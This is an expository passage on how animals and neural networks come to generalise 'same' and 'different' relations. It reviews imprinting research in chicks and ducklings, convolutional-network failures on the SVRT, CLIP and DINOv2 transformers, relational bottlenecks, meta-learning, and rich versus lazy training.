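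In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) simulated evolution in a population of neural networks. Each network trains briefly on a task, and its score after training determines its chance of becoming a parent. Its offspring inherit the weights it had before training, not the learned ones, with some random noise added. Selection therefore favours starting weights from which a network learns well, whether or not they perform well at first.

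In one experiment, the networks had to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations, an evolved network with no further training kept the pole up for 5.3 steps on average, compared with 6.9 for an untrained network with random weights. Although evolution had not improved balancing without training, the evolved network's choices between left and right agreed with those of fully trained networks more often than expected by chance.

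In a second experiment, evolution made networks faster at learning the attributes of a set of plants and animals. Networks with random weights needed 1,597 passes through the data on average to reach the required standard. Those with 4,000 generations of evolution behind them needed 148, although their error before training was no lower. Networks usually learn to separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, before narrower ones, such as birds and fish, but the most evolved networks did not follow this sequence.

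Evolution can provide a skill at birth or the ability to learn faster, and one can appear without the other. The compressed networks of Shuvaev and colleagues started with a skill but learned no faster, while the networks of Midler and Pan Vazquez started with no visible skill but learned about 11 times faster. The ducklings' bias seems closer to the second case. If it was a readiness to notice the relation, rather than a preference for "same" or "different", it would have become visible only after they had seen a pair of objects.

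The parallel is limited because the evolved networks learned the same task their ancestors were selected for, and the experiment measured speed of learning, not transfer to new objects. Part of the gain may also come from something simpler than knowledge of the task, such as a better overall spread of weight sizes. Shuvaev and colleagues found signs of this when they randomly shuffled the weights of their digit network. Its starting accuracy fell to chance, but it still learned much faster than usual. Shuffling the evolved networks' weights too would show how much of the 11-fold gain depends on their arrangement.

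### Many weak biases together

An inherited bias can also mislead. A chick strongly attracted to its mother's colours might follow a flower of the same colour. *Multiple weak biases support adaptive choices without prior experience* (Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort, 2026) describes this risk in general terms and proposes that newborn animals reduce it by combining many weak biases. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026) gives the example of reddish colour, upward movement and changes in speed, which together predict the presence of a hen much better than any one of them does alone.

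An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one object in ten is a hen. A hen shows each of the three cues 80% of the time and any other object shows each 20% of the time, with each cue independent of the other two. A chick with strong biases approaches anything that shows a single cue, while a chick with weaker biases approaches only when the attractions of more than one cue add up.

| Cues needed before the chick approaches | Hens approached | Other objects approached | Share of approaches that lead to a hen |
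|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99% | 49% | 18% |
| At least two | 90% | 10% | 49% |
| All three | 51% | 1% | 88% |

Requiring two cues makes the chick miss about a tenth of the hens it would otherwise recognize, but cuts its mistakes by almost four-fifths. The chick doesn't need to learn to do this, because it only needs attractions to each cue that add together. The benefit depends on the cues being fairly independent. If red objects also tended to move upwards, seeing both cues would be little better evidence of a hen than seeing one.

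The model could explain why so many newborn preferences are weak, such as the chicks' preference for a walking hen made of points of light. Laboratories usually present one cue at a time, and under the model a single cue should not be decisive. The ducklings' 68% would fit this pattern if a relation were one weak influence among several. But small effects can also come from noisy measurements or poorly chosen stimuli, so weak preferences alone do not confirm the model. A better test would measure the response to each cue separately and then check whether combinations attract animals as strongly as the model predicts.

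### Present at hatching is not the same as in the genes

Zador's best evidence for inherited behaviour comes from deer mice. Different species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young mice reared by a foster mother of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. This rules out learning from the mother after birth. Nobody has done a comparable experiment on the ducklings' response to relations, and even fostering cannot rule out the effects of experience before birth.

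The developing brain produces activity of its own. Before an animal can see, bursts of activity called retinal waves spread across the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Neighbouring cells fire together as a wave passes, so even without light, the brain can learn which cells are neighbours. This activity could act as training data for a duckling's brain before it hatches.

Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) reported in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* that newborn chicks kept treating objects as permanent even when their experience contradicted this. An online commentary, *Woods new preprint on object permanence*, discusses several explanations. The chicks' learning machinery may have a strong inherited bias, it may have been trained in the egg by retinal waves, or the behaviour may come from circuits deep in the brain that do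 not learn. All three explanations predict that a chick will behave correctly at its first test, so such a test cannot tell them apart.

Nobody has shown that retinal waves can teach a brain to compare objects. They could plausibly help with an earlier step. A wave sends a similar pattern across different parts of the retina, and a brain that learned to treat those patterns as alike would be better prepared to match two objects in different places. Disrupting the waves in duck eggs and then repeating the imprinting experiment would test this, provided the ducklings could still see normally.

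Such a result would not remove genes from the explanation, because genes build the retina that produces the waves. Hinton and Nowlan made the related point in 1987 that genes can specify the ingredients of an adaptive process and let the process reach the outcome. Supplying a source of training data may be an efficient way to wire a brain when the genome is too small to list the connections.

An inherited preference may not be visible at hatching. According to McCabe, chicks left quietly in a dark incubator do not develop the usual preference for a model hen. The preference appears if someone takes them out and puts them in a running wheel, even in the dark. This handling gives the chicks no information about what a hen looks like, so it must trigger the preference without teaching it.

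### The tissue that stores imprinting

Neuroscientists know more about where a chick stores what it imprints on than about how it generalises. The best-studied region is the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM, a small part of the forebrain. In the evidence McCabe reviews, removing the IMM on both sides of the brain before training prevents imprinting. After training, more sites in the IMM respond to the familiar object, while responses to an alternative object hardly change.

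In another experiment, researchers came close to writing a memory directly by stimulating the IMM electrically for five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulse trains a second. The chicks later approached a light flashing at the rate they had received. Stimulating two other visual areas in the same way had no such effect.

The left IMM holds the imprinting memory over the first day, while the right IMM helps to establish a second store outside the IMM, which researchers call S′. In chicks with different parts of this system removed, the left IMM was enough to remember the imprinting object, but classing two stimuli together depended on S′. Generalising from one stimulus to another may therefore use different tissue from remembering either of them.

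The location of S′ is still uncertain. Behroozi, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*, scanned 17 chicks that had spent two days with a red or blue flickering ball. They propose that long-term memory is spread over a network that includes the hippocampus and an area thought to resemble the mammalian prefrontal cortex. But when they combined the two groups, no region responded more to the familiar colour than to the other. The network appeared only in the chicks raised with red, a colour that chicks prefer anyway. In a separate behavioural test, chicks raised with blue did not reliably prefer blue to red. Some of the activity may therefore reflect a preference for red rather than memory.

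All this work concerns chicks, and nearly all of it used single objects. McCabe's review cites the duckling result as a behavioural finding and does not connect it to particular neurons. Nobody appears to have identified a circuit for sameness in chicks or ducklings.

The brain may not need a dedicated circuit for comparing objects. Neurons in the right IMM respond more strongly to unfamiliar chicks than to familiar ones. If neurons also responded less to the second of two matching objects than to the second of two different ones, the strength of that response would indicate whether the objects matched. An existing signal for novelty could then also serve as a signal for difference, with few extra genetic instructions. Recording from the IMM while a duckling looks from one object to the other would test this directly.

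## Why did early image networks fail to learn "same" and "different"?

Between about 2016 and 2022, researchers repeatedly found that networks able to name the objects in photographs could not reliably judge whether two simple shapes were the same. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) and Gupta and colleagues report that networks trained in other ways have since done much better. The early failures are still informative because they show several ways a network can answer correctly on familiar images without learning a relation that carries over to new ones.

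### Puzzles with random shapes

Much of this research used the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*. Each of its 23 problems requires sorting small black-and-white images into two groups by a hidden rule. In the first problem, every image contains two irregular outlines, which are identical in one group and different in the other. Other problems depend on position, such as whether one shape is inside another. A program draws the shapes at random, so remembering earlier ones doesn't help.

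Twenty people attempted all 23 problems, sorting one image at a time and seeing the right answer after each. They succeeded in 397 of 460 attempts, after about six images on average. A standard learning program of the time was no better than guessing after ten examples of each group. After 10,000 examples, it still got more than a quarter of the images wrong on six of the problems.

Even a good score could be misleading. In one problem, a small shape lies inside a large one in one group of images and outside it in the other. Fleuret and colleagues found that a program could sort 91% of these images correctly just by measuring how spread out the black pixels were, without detecting either shape.

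Convolutional networks soon became very good at naming objects. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* (Stabinger, Peer and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on ImageNet, the one person tested left the right answer out of their top five guesses 5.1% of the time. The first network to beat this had an error rate of 4.94%, and by 2020 the rate had fallen to about 1.2%. Stabinger and colleagues distinguish perceptual concepts, such as "cup", from relational ones, such as "same". Cups tend to look alike, so a network can learn filters that detect their typical features, but pairs of identical things have no typical look. Matthew Ricci, a machine learning researcher at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that sameness is the simplest question about an image that has "nothing to do with its features".

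### Position was easy and sameness was hard

By 2016 several groups had found that convolutional networks did poorly on the SVRT, but each had tried only a few designs, so poor settings might have been to blame. To check this, *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) trained nine convolutional networks on every problem, with a million images per problem. The networks had two, four or six convolutional layers and one of three filter sizes. Even the best did worse on the same-different problems than on the spatial ones, and on a few they were barely better than guessing. All nine learned the spatial problems about equally well, but extra layers clearly helped on the same-different problems. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* later independently confirmed the gap between the two kinds of problem.

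The SVRT problems also differ in the number and size of their shapes, which might explain the gap. Kim and colleagues therefore built a second test in which both tasks used the same images. Each image contained small squares filled with random pixel patterns. In one task, the network decided whether two squares had the same pattern, and in the other, whether the squares were arranged horizontally or vertically. Each network trained on 20 million images, and the researchers repeated every condition ten times from different starting weights.

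Every network learned the arrangement task almost immediately and came close to 100% accuracy. On the sameness task, accuracy either jumped suddenly or stayed at chance. When images were more than 60 pixels across, over half of the networks never did better than chance. Among those that did learn, accuracy fell as the images became larger or contained more squares. Wider and deeper networks were more accurate when they learned, but they more often failed to learn.

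A further experiment tested transfer to a new object in a relation network, which adds to a convolutional network a component that compares every pair of locations in the image. The researchers trained it on 11 of the 12 possible combinations of six colours and two shapes. If they left out the cyan square, for example, the network still saw cyan circles and green squares. It reached about 90% accuracy on the combinations it had trained on, but stayed at chance on images containing the missing one, even after hundreds of thousands of examples. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, contrasted this failure with the ducklings' success.

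### Memorising pairs or comparing them

A network can succeed in training and fail on new objects by memorising which pairs count as "same". With 100 kinds of object, there are 100 like pairs and 4,950 unlike pairs. The network could store a template for each like pair and answer "different" whenever no template matches. It would be right about all 5,050 pairs. But two identical objects of a 101st kind would match no template, so the network would call them "different".

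The other way is to compare the objects in the two places, as a brain circuit could do instead of storing a table. A network could subtract one object's description from the other's and answer "same" if the difference is zero, even for the 101st kind of object.

Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network learns the second solution, because both solutions have zero error on the 5,050 pairs. As with the two red spheres, more than one rule fits the examples, so which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias.

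More varied training can make memorising less practical. With 1,000 kinds of object there are 499,500 "different" pairs, and a network with limited capacity may not be able to store even the 1,000 "same" pairs. The results from the monkeys and pigeons in the reward experiments are consistent with this, since those animals also needed varied training before they could generalise.

The relation network plausibly failed because it memorised its training pairs. It was trained on 11 kinds of object, which make only 11 pairs of identical objects and 55 pairs of different ones. If half of the test images showed two identical objects of the kind left out of training, a network that had memorised the 11 identical pairs would get that half wrong and the other half right, scoring exactly 50%.

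Memorisation does not explain the results with patterned squares. Kim and colleagues varied the squares from three to seven pixels across, which raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 563 trillion. No network could memorise that many, and almost every large pattern in training was new to the network. Yet the size of the squares made no noticeable difference to learning. The networks that learned must therefore have been comparing patterns in some way.

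Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks detected sameness with "subtraction templates", which are filters with a positive region and a negative region. Identical patterns falling on the two regions cancel out, whatever the patterns are. But each template works only for squares a certain distance apart in a certain direction. Two squares four pixels across can be placed relative to each other in about 1,400 ways in a 30-pixel image and about 62,000 ways in a 180-pixel image. If so, the networks' rule worked for any pattern but only for the arrangements their templates covered, which would explain why larger images caused so much trouble and more varied patterns caused none.

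The researchers inferred these templates from how well the networks learned, not by inspecting the filters. They also tested the idea by putting each square in a separate image and feeding the two images through identical copies of a convolutional network. This setup, called a Siamese network, learned the sameness task at every image size within five million examples. Separating the objects by hand removed most of the difficulty, which supports the explanation.

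### Deeper networks and new drawings

Kim and colleagues concluded that networks probably need something like attention or working memory to handle relations. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, showed that the SVRT does not require such a mechanism. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers). After pretraining on ImageNet, it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems with only 28,000 training images. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that residual networks exceed 99% accuracy on the first problem, while AlexNet, an older and shallower network, remains at chance.

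When Funke and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 images, ResNet-50 again did worse on sameness than on spatial problems. They argue that this gap cannot show a basic difference from human vision, because adults who take the test already have a lifetime of visual experience. A person trained from scratch might also find sameness harder.

But in these successes, the same program generated the training and test images. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) took pretrained residual networks, trained them further on the first SVRT problem, and tested them on the same problem redrawn in nine other styles. Their score is the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen "same" image as more likely to be "same" than a randomly chosen "different" one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores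 1. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Test images | Score |
|---|---|
| New images in the training style | Above 0.9 |
| Irregular polygons, regular polygons, or outlines with a gap | 0.8 or higher |
| Thicker lines, or unlike pairs made by scrambling one of the shapes | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Coloured lines, filled shapes, joined open squares, or arrows | 0.7 or lower |

Drawing two outlines in colour instead of black does not change whether they match, so a network that had learned the relation should still have classified them correctly. Residual networks with 18 to 152 layers showed the same general pattern, so depth alone did not solve the problem.

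Broader training helped only partly. When Puebla and Bowers trained networks on all ten styles and tested them on four new ones, the networks did acceptably on rectangles but poorly on straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. Yet they were almost perfect at judging whether the lower object in the same images was to the left or right of the upper one. They could evidently locate the objects, so their difficulty was comparing them.

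Some of these new tests may also have been hard because the differences were subtle. Mismatched straight lines could differ in length by as little as four pixels, and mismatched connected circles differed only in whether the larger circle was at the top or the bottom. The networks mostly erred by calling mismatched pairs "same". A network that compares objects only roughly would make this mistake, as might a person who glanced at the images, whereas a network relying on a stored list of matching pairs would tend to make the opposite one. The failures on coloured and filled shapes are stronger evidence that the networks had not learned the relation, because those shapes came from the same procedure as the irregular polygons, which the networks handled well.

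Puebla and Bowers also tried Siamese networks, with the objects already separated. Performance on the connected squares rose from poor to excellent, but the networks still failed to generalise fully to every new style. Separating the objects therefore solves the problem of locating them, but a network must also represent unfamiliar objects in a way that lets it compare them. Puebla and Bowers concluded that the convolutional networks of the time could not learn the relation and that "some sort of symbolic machinery" might be necessary.

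### Equality without symbols

Around 2000, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that common kinds of neural network could not learn a general rule of equality, and that a mind needs built-in symbols to do so. A symbol here works like a variable in algebra, where the rule "x equals y" applies to whatever x and y stand for. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, agreed that the networks in that debate had failed but attributed the failure to how their inputs represented objects.

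Those networks often had a separate input for each object or property, set to 1 when it was present and 0 otherwise. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input it carries. If no circle appears in training, the "circle" input is always 0, so the weights attached to it keep their random starting values. When a circle first appears in the test, its signal passes through these untrained weights, and the network fails however many examples of other shapes it has seen.

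Geiger and colleagues instead described each object by a list of random numbers, so that every object used every input. Their network had a single layer of hidden units between its inputs and its output. They trained it on pairs labelled equal or unequal and tested it on objects that had not appeared in training. It beat chance almost immediately and became nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 pairs. These figures come from the best of many settings the researchers tried, so they show what such a network can achieve rather than its typical performance.

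A small example shows how ordinary weights can compute equality. Suppose two numbers describe each object, (a₁, a₂) for the first and (b₁, b₂) for the second. Four hidden units calculate a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂, and each replaces a negative result with 0. Their sum is

|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|

which is 0 only if the objects are identical. For (3, 5) and (3, 5) the sum is 0, and for (3, 5) and (1, 6) it is 3. The same weights work for numbers the network has never met. This is the comparing solution from earlier, built without a list or an explicit symbol for "same".

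Harder versions of the task needed more data. Geiger and colleagues also gave networks two pairs at a time and asked whether both had the same relation, a task that some psychologists thought required language. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples. When the researchers reused a network that had already learned simple equality, it beat chance with no training on the new task and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. But they had arranged the reused parts by hand, so the network did not have to learn to break the problem down this way.

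These networks also had an easier task than the image networks. Each object had its own set of inputs, as in a Siamese network, and identical objects were represented by exactly the same numbers. An image network has to find and represent the objects before it can compare them. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not solve the case of two different pictures of one object, which a duckling faces whenever it sees two matching objects from different angles.

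Their result still makes an animal's success weaker evidence that its brain uses symbols. Bees can learn sameness and newborn babies respond to repeated syllables, so if success always required symbols, both would have them. Geiger and colleagues add that crediting both with symbols would not explain why some sameness tasks are easy and others take thousands of trials. Likewise, even if ducklings did learn the relation, that would not show that they have a symbol for it.

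It also does not show that ducklings learn as these networks do. The networks needed about a thousand labelled pairs, half equal and half unequal, whereas each duckling saw one pair and received no labels. Geiger and colleagues suggest that perceptual experience and evolved perceptual systems may act as a kind of pretraining for animals. In their simplest task, networks learned equality from fewer examples if the numbers describing the objects had first been tuned to encode properties such as colour, and they needed fewer still when the numbers were tuned for more properties.

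## What lets a neural network carry sameness over to new objects?

Some networks can now apply sameness to objects and drawing styles that are new to them. Researchers have achieved this by pretraining networks on far more pictures, building comparison into the architecture, changing the training procedure, and training very large models on images and text together. Each approach supplies the missing inductive bias differently and has its own weaknesses.

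### Pretraining on hundreds of millions of pictures

Puebla and Bowers' networks, which were pretrained on ImageNet, generalised poorly from black outlines to coloured or filled shapes. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues compared ImageNet pretraining with CLIP, in which a network learns to match pictures with their captions. CLIP used 400 million pictures, while the ImageNet collections contain between 1.2 and 14 million.

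The researchers prepared four kinds of image: irregular outlines like those in the SVRT, handwritten characters, shapes with colour and texture, and photographs of objects on a white background. They tuned each network on 6,400 images of one kind and tested it on all four, always with objects it had not seen. The table gives the accuracy of a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP. Accuracy from guessing would be 50%.

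| Tuned on | Tested on outlines | Tested on characters | Tested on coloured shapes | Tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Characters | 55% | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| Coloured shapes | 50% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

Without pretraining, the same transformer was at chance even on new outlines. With CLIP pretraining, tuning on outlines alone gave nearly perfect accuracy on everything else, although one of the five training runs did much worse. When tuned on photographs instead, the network was at chance on outlines.

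The choice of training images explains much of this. Any two different objects in the coloured set differed in colour, texture and shape, so "same colour" fitted the examples as well as "same in every respect". Outlines can be compared only by shape. Tartaglini and colleagues tested which rule the networks had learned by showing them pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes. The network tuned on coloured shapes classified 89% of these pairs as "same", compared with only 2% for one tuned on plain grey silhouettes. As with the red spheres, an existing bias, here towards colour and texture, determined which rule the first network learned.

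A harder test used realistic scenes with two solid objects on a table. The objects could be turned to different angles, so two copies of the same object no longer matched pixel for pixel. The CLIP transformers still scored 80–90% with no further training. This is close to the case Geiger and colleagues left unsolved. But the scenes contained only 16 kinds of object.

CLIP's advantage could come from the number of pictures it was trained on, their variety, or captions with phrases such as "two of". The architecture also matters. After fine-tuning on outlines, a convolutional network with the same pretraining averaged 84% on other kinds of image, compared with 98% for the transformer. One likely reason is that a transformer can relate distant patches of an image starting in its first layer.

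A network probably doesn't need captions in its training to carry sameness over to new objects. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) found that a transformer pretrained with DINOv2, which uses pictures without captions, did as well as one pretrained with CLIP, which uses both. Both transformers scored at least 97% on new images in two tasks. The first was to judge whether two objects matched in both colour and shape. The second was to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, so two pairs that each contained different objects counted as a match.

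### First describing the objects, then comparing them

Lepori and colleagues also looked at how the successful transformers worked. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which move information between patches. In the first half of the CLIP network, most heads moved information between patches of the same object. Around the sixth of its 12 layers, heads that linked one object to the other became dominant. In the task with two pairs, links within each pair peaked first, followed by links between the pairs, which is the order the task requires.

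The researchers edited the network's internal signals to check what the early layers contribute. They located the part that stored an object's colour and replaced it with the corresponding part from another image. If the new colour made the two objects match, the network's answer usually changed to "same". They could change shape in the same way without affecting colour. The early layers therefore represent each object and keep its properties separate.

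A second set of edits tested how general the comparison was. The researchers gave both objects an invented colour that matched nothing in the images. The network usually judged the objects correctly when the invented colour was the sum of the signals for two real colours, and somewhat less often when it was a blend of two real colours. It failed when the invented colour was a list of random numbers. This network does more than look up pairs in a stored list, but its comparison is less general than Geiger and colleagues' subtraction, which works for any numbers.

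In the task with two pairs, adding one fixed set of numbers to the signals for a matching pair made the network treat it as a mismatched pair, whatever the objects were. So the network had an internal signal for "different" that did not depend on the objects. The edit worked reliably only at the fifth layer, where the comparison was taking place.

Transformers can also learn these two stages without pretraining. Lepori and colleagues trained transformers from random weights and added one or both of two terms to the objective. One term favoured storing colour and shape separately, and the other favoured moving information within objects first and between them later.

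| Extra terms in the objective | One pair: same or different? | Two pairs: same relation? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 50% |
| Separate colour and shape | 95% | 54% |
| Objects first, then comparison | 94% | 50% |
| Both | Not reported | 94% |

The architecture was therefore capable of the harder task, but the network did not learn the solution through ordinary training on a small set of images. Even with both terms, accuracy on the harder task fell to 77% when colours and shapes appeared in new combinations. The researchers had also placed every object inside the patches, which made it easier for the network to find where each object begins and ends.

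Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, looked for relations in networks pretrained only on pictures, without any tuning. They used puzzles from ARC, a collection in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. For each example, they subtracted the network's representation of the first grid from its representation of the second. The difference identified the correct rule out of 794 with 87% accuracy, compared with 44% for raw pixels and 38% for an untrained network.

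Much of this signal depended on colour. Recolouring the grid to be identified reduced accuracy to about 60%. The same networks did poorly on Bongard problems, in which one set of pictures shares a concept that another set lacks. They assigned new pictures to the right set only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Even if a pretrained network represents relations, its overall judgement of similarity may still depend mainly on objects. People can see that a row of matches at successive stages of burning resembles a row of bananas at successive stages of ripening. In *Relational Visual Similarity*, Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025) used standard similarity measures to search a large collection for the closest match to each of 1,000 pictures. GPT-4o then rated how well each match shared the original's relation, from 0 to 10. Matches chosen by CLIP averaged 5.9, and those chosen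 by DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, averaged 5.1. To improve on this, the researchers tuned a model that handles both images and language on pictures whose captions described a pattern but named no objects. The captions removed the objects from the training signal, and an architecture can also remove them from the signals inside the network.

### Passing on only the comparison

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, define a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that passes only the relations between items to the part of a network that reasons. The usual way to build one is with a dot product. The network represents each of two objects as a list of numbers, multiplies the lists entry by entry, and adds up the products. The next layer receives only the total.

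Suppose two numbers describe an object's colour and two more describe its shape. Red is (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1), while a sphere is (1, 0) and a cube is (0, 1). A red sphere is then (1, 0, 1, 0). Green is (0.6, 0.8) and a pyramid is (0.8, 0.6), but neither appeared in training.

| First object | Second object | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | Red sphere | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Red sphere | Blue cube | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
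| Green pyramid | Green pyramid | 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.36 = 2 |
| Red sphere | Red cube | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Red sphere | Blue sphere | 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |

A layer that has learned from red spheres that a total of 2 means "same" will also be right about green pyramids, because both cases give it the same input. It cannot memorise red spheres, because its input doesn't identify the colour or shape. The example works because the numbers for each colour and each shape have the same overall size. Otherwise the total would also depend on the size of an object's numbers.

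This may also explain why the relation network in the previous section failed on a missing combination of colour and shape. Its general-purpose comparing component could pass on details of the objects along with the comparison. Webb and colleagues argue that such a design lets a network learn shortcuts that work only for the training objects.

*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) introduced an early test of the idea, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). One part of the network describes each picture and stores the description in a memory. A second part produces the answer. It receives information about how closely the current picture matches the stored ones, but not the descriptions themselves.

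The researchers used pictures of 100 written characters. In the most extreme condition, the network learned "same" and "different" from two characters and was tested on the other 98. It scored at least 95%, as it did on three harder tasks with similarly few characters. None of the six other designs tested, which included a transformer and a relation network, generalised in the most extreme conditions.

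Two characters make only four ordered pairs, and four is the smallest number of examples from which the ESBN learned a relation, according to the 2023 review. Comparable memory networks without the bottleneck need about ten times as much data and generalise less well. These figures count distinct problems, not training steps. The task was easier than a duckling's in one respect, because the network received each character as a separate picture, as a Siamese network does. All the designs generalised significantly worse without a step that rescales the descriptions within each problem.

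A bottleneck also loses information. In the red sphere example, a red cube and a blue sphere both give a total of 1 when compared with the red sphere, so the next layer cannot distinguish a match in colour from a match in shape. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) introduces a simpler network called CoRelNet, which calculates a table of dot products and bases its answer on that table alone. The table below compares CoRelNet with an ordinary transformer on shapes that were not in either network's training data.

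| Task | CoRelNet | Transformer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 95% | 96% | 50% |
| Do two rows of objects follow the same pattern? | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Do the colours match, and do the shapes match? | 47% | 89% | 25% |

The bottleneck made no difference to plain sameness here, was decisive for patterns, and seriously hurt performance when the answer depended on which property matched. The ESBN did worse than CoRelNet on all three tasks and scored only 61% on plain sameness, so its success with written characters did not carry over to every kind of picture.

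One remedy is to make several comparisons side by side, so that one can track colour and another shape. The Abstractor, a network Webb and colleagues describe, can do this. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that a bottleneck may also help a network discover which properties to separate. But some problems depend on the objects themselves. A duckling whose brain passed on only comparisons could not tell its mother from another duck whose parts were related in the same way. Webb and colleagues suggest a graded bottleneck that lets some detail through, because human reasoning also uses both relations and the details of particular objects.

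### Training on what carries over

Gupta and colleagues kept an ordinary convolutional architecture and changed how they trained it. They used the ten kinds of same-different image from Puebla and Bowers's study. Each kind counts as a task t with its own error score Lₜ. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights φ that makes the total error small:

Ordinary: minimise Σₜ Lₜ(φ)

Meta-learning looks for starting weights θ that make the total error small after the network has practised on each task:

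Meta-learned: minimise Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

The gradient, ∇Lₜ(θ), points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is the size of the practice step. Subtracting the gradient moves the weights towards a lower error on that task.

An invented example with a single weight shows how much the goals of ordinary training and meta-learning can differ. The first task has the error (φ − 1)², which is zero at φ = 1, and the second has the error 4(φ + 1)², which is zero at φ = −1. Ordinary training settles at φ = −0.6, close to the second solution, because the second error is steeper. With α = 0.1, a single practice step removes 80% of the distance to the second solution but only 20% of the distance to the first. Meta-learning therefore settles at θ = 0.6, close to the solution of the task that practice improves more slowly.

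| Weight | Total error before practice | Total error after one practice step on each task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 (ordinary training) | 3.2 | 1.66 |
| 0.6 (meta-learning) | 10.4 | 0.51 |

The meta-learned weight looks worse until the network has trained on the task. Midler and Pan Vazquez used evolution as the outer loop, and their networks likewise showed no skill at first and then learned quickly.

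In the real experiment, each round of training used images of one kind. In the inner loop, the network practised on four to ten labelled images. It then judged three other images, and the outer loop adjusted the starting weights so that the same practice would have led to better judgements. Memorising objects helps little here, because the three test images contain new ones. Ordinary training, by contrast, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the images the network has just processed.

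For a fair comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained the ordinary networks on the same images, without dividing them into practice and test. With 1,000 rounds for each of the ten kinds, this comes to about 100,000 images if the four practice sizes were equally common. After ordinary training, networks with two, four and six convolutional layers performed at chance on average, with exceptions such as a two-layer network that reached 99% on scrambled shapes. With meta-learning, the two-layer network stayed at chance on most kinds of image, but the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten.

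The researchers then left out one kind of image at a time, trained the six-layer network on the other nine, and tested it on the missing kind. It scored about 95% or more on seven of the ten kinds. It did worse on arrows, straight lines and scrambled shapes, which had also been the hardest for Puebla and Bowers's much deeper networks. It still beat chance on lines, the hardest kind, which two of those deeper networks had not done.

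This is strong evidence that the training procedure alone can supply a useful bias, because the architecture and the images did not change. The comparison with Puebla and Bowers is less fair. If the final tests had the same format as the training rounds, the network could learn from a few labelled images of the missing kind before it was scored, which the earlier networks could not do. The failure of ordinary training is also specific to the settings and amount of data that Gupta and colleagues used.

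### When training produces a general rule

Less visible training choices, such as the scale of the weights and the size of the steps, matter too because they influence whether training reshapes a network's internal features or mostly reweights the ones it started with. Researchers call the first case "rich" learning and the second "lazy". In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) worked out how each affects the learning of sameness in a small network with one hidden layer. They described each object with a list of random numbers, as Geiger and colleagues did.

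They first built a solution by hand. In simplified form, let s₁ be the sum of the first object's numbers and s₂ the sum of the second's. The network calculates

|s₁ + s₂| − ρ |s₁ − s₂|

and answers "same" if the result is positive. For identical objects the second part is zero, so the answer is right whatever the objects are. For different objects, the answer is right with probability (2/π) arctan ρ. That is 50% if ρ = 1, 94% if ρ = 10 and over 99% if ρ = 100. The network therefore has to add and subtract the two objects, and to give the subtraction much more weight.

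Rich training finds weights of this form by itself. Tong and Pehlevan derived an approximate formula for its accuracy on new objects after training on pairs made from L objects:

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½ Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The formula gives 91% for three training objects, 97% for five and over 99.9% for ten. It does not include the length of the lists, and simulations confirmed that length made no difference.

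Lazy training cannot form the required weights, because its features hardly move from their random starting point. It has to rely on statistical differences between like and unlike pairs, such as how widely their sums vary. It can still succeed, but it needs many more objects, and the number grows at worst with the square of the list's length, even though length has nothing to do with whether two objects match.

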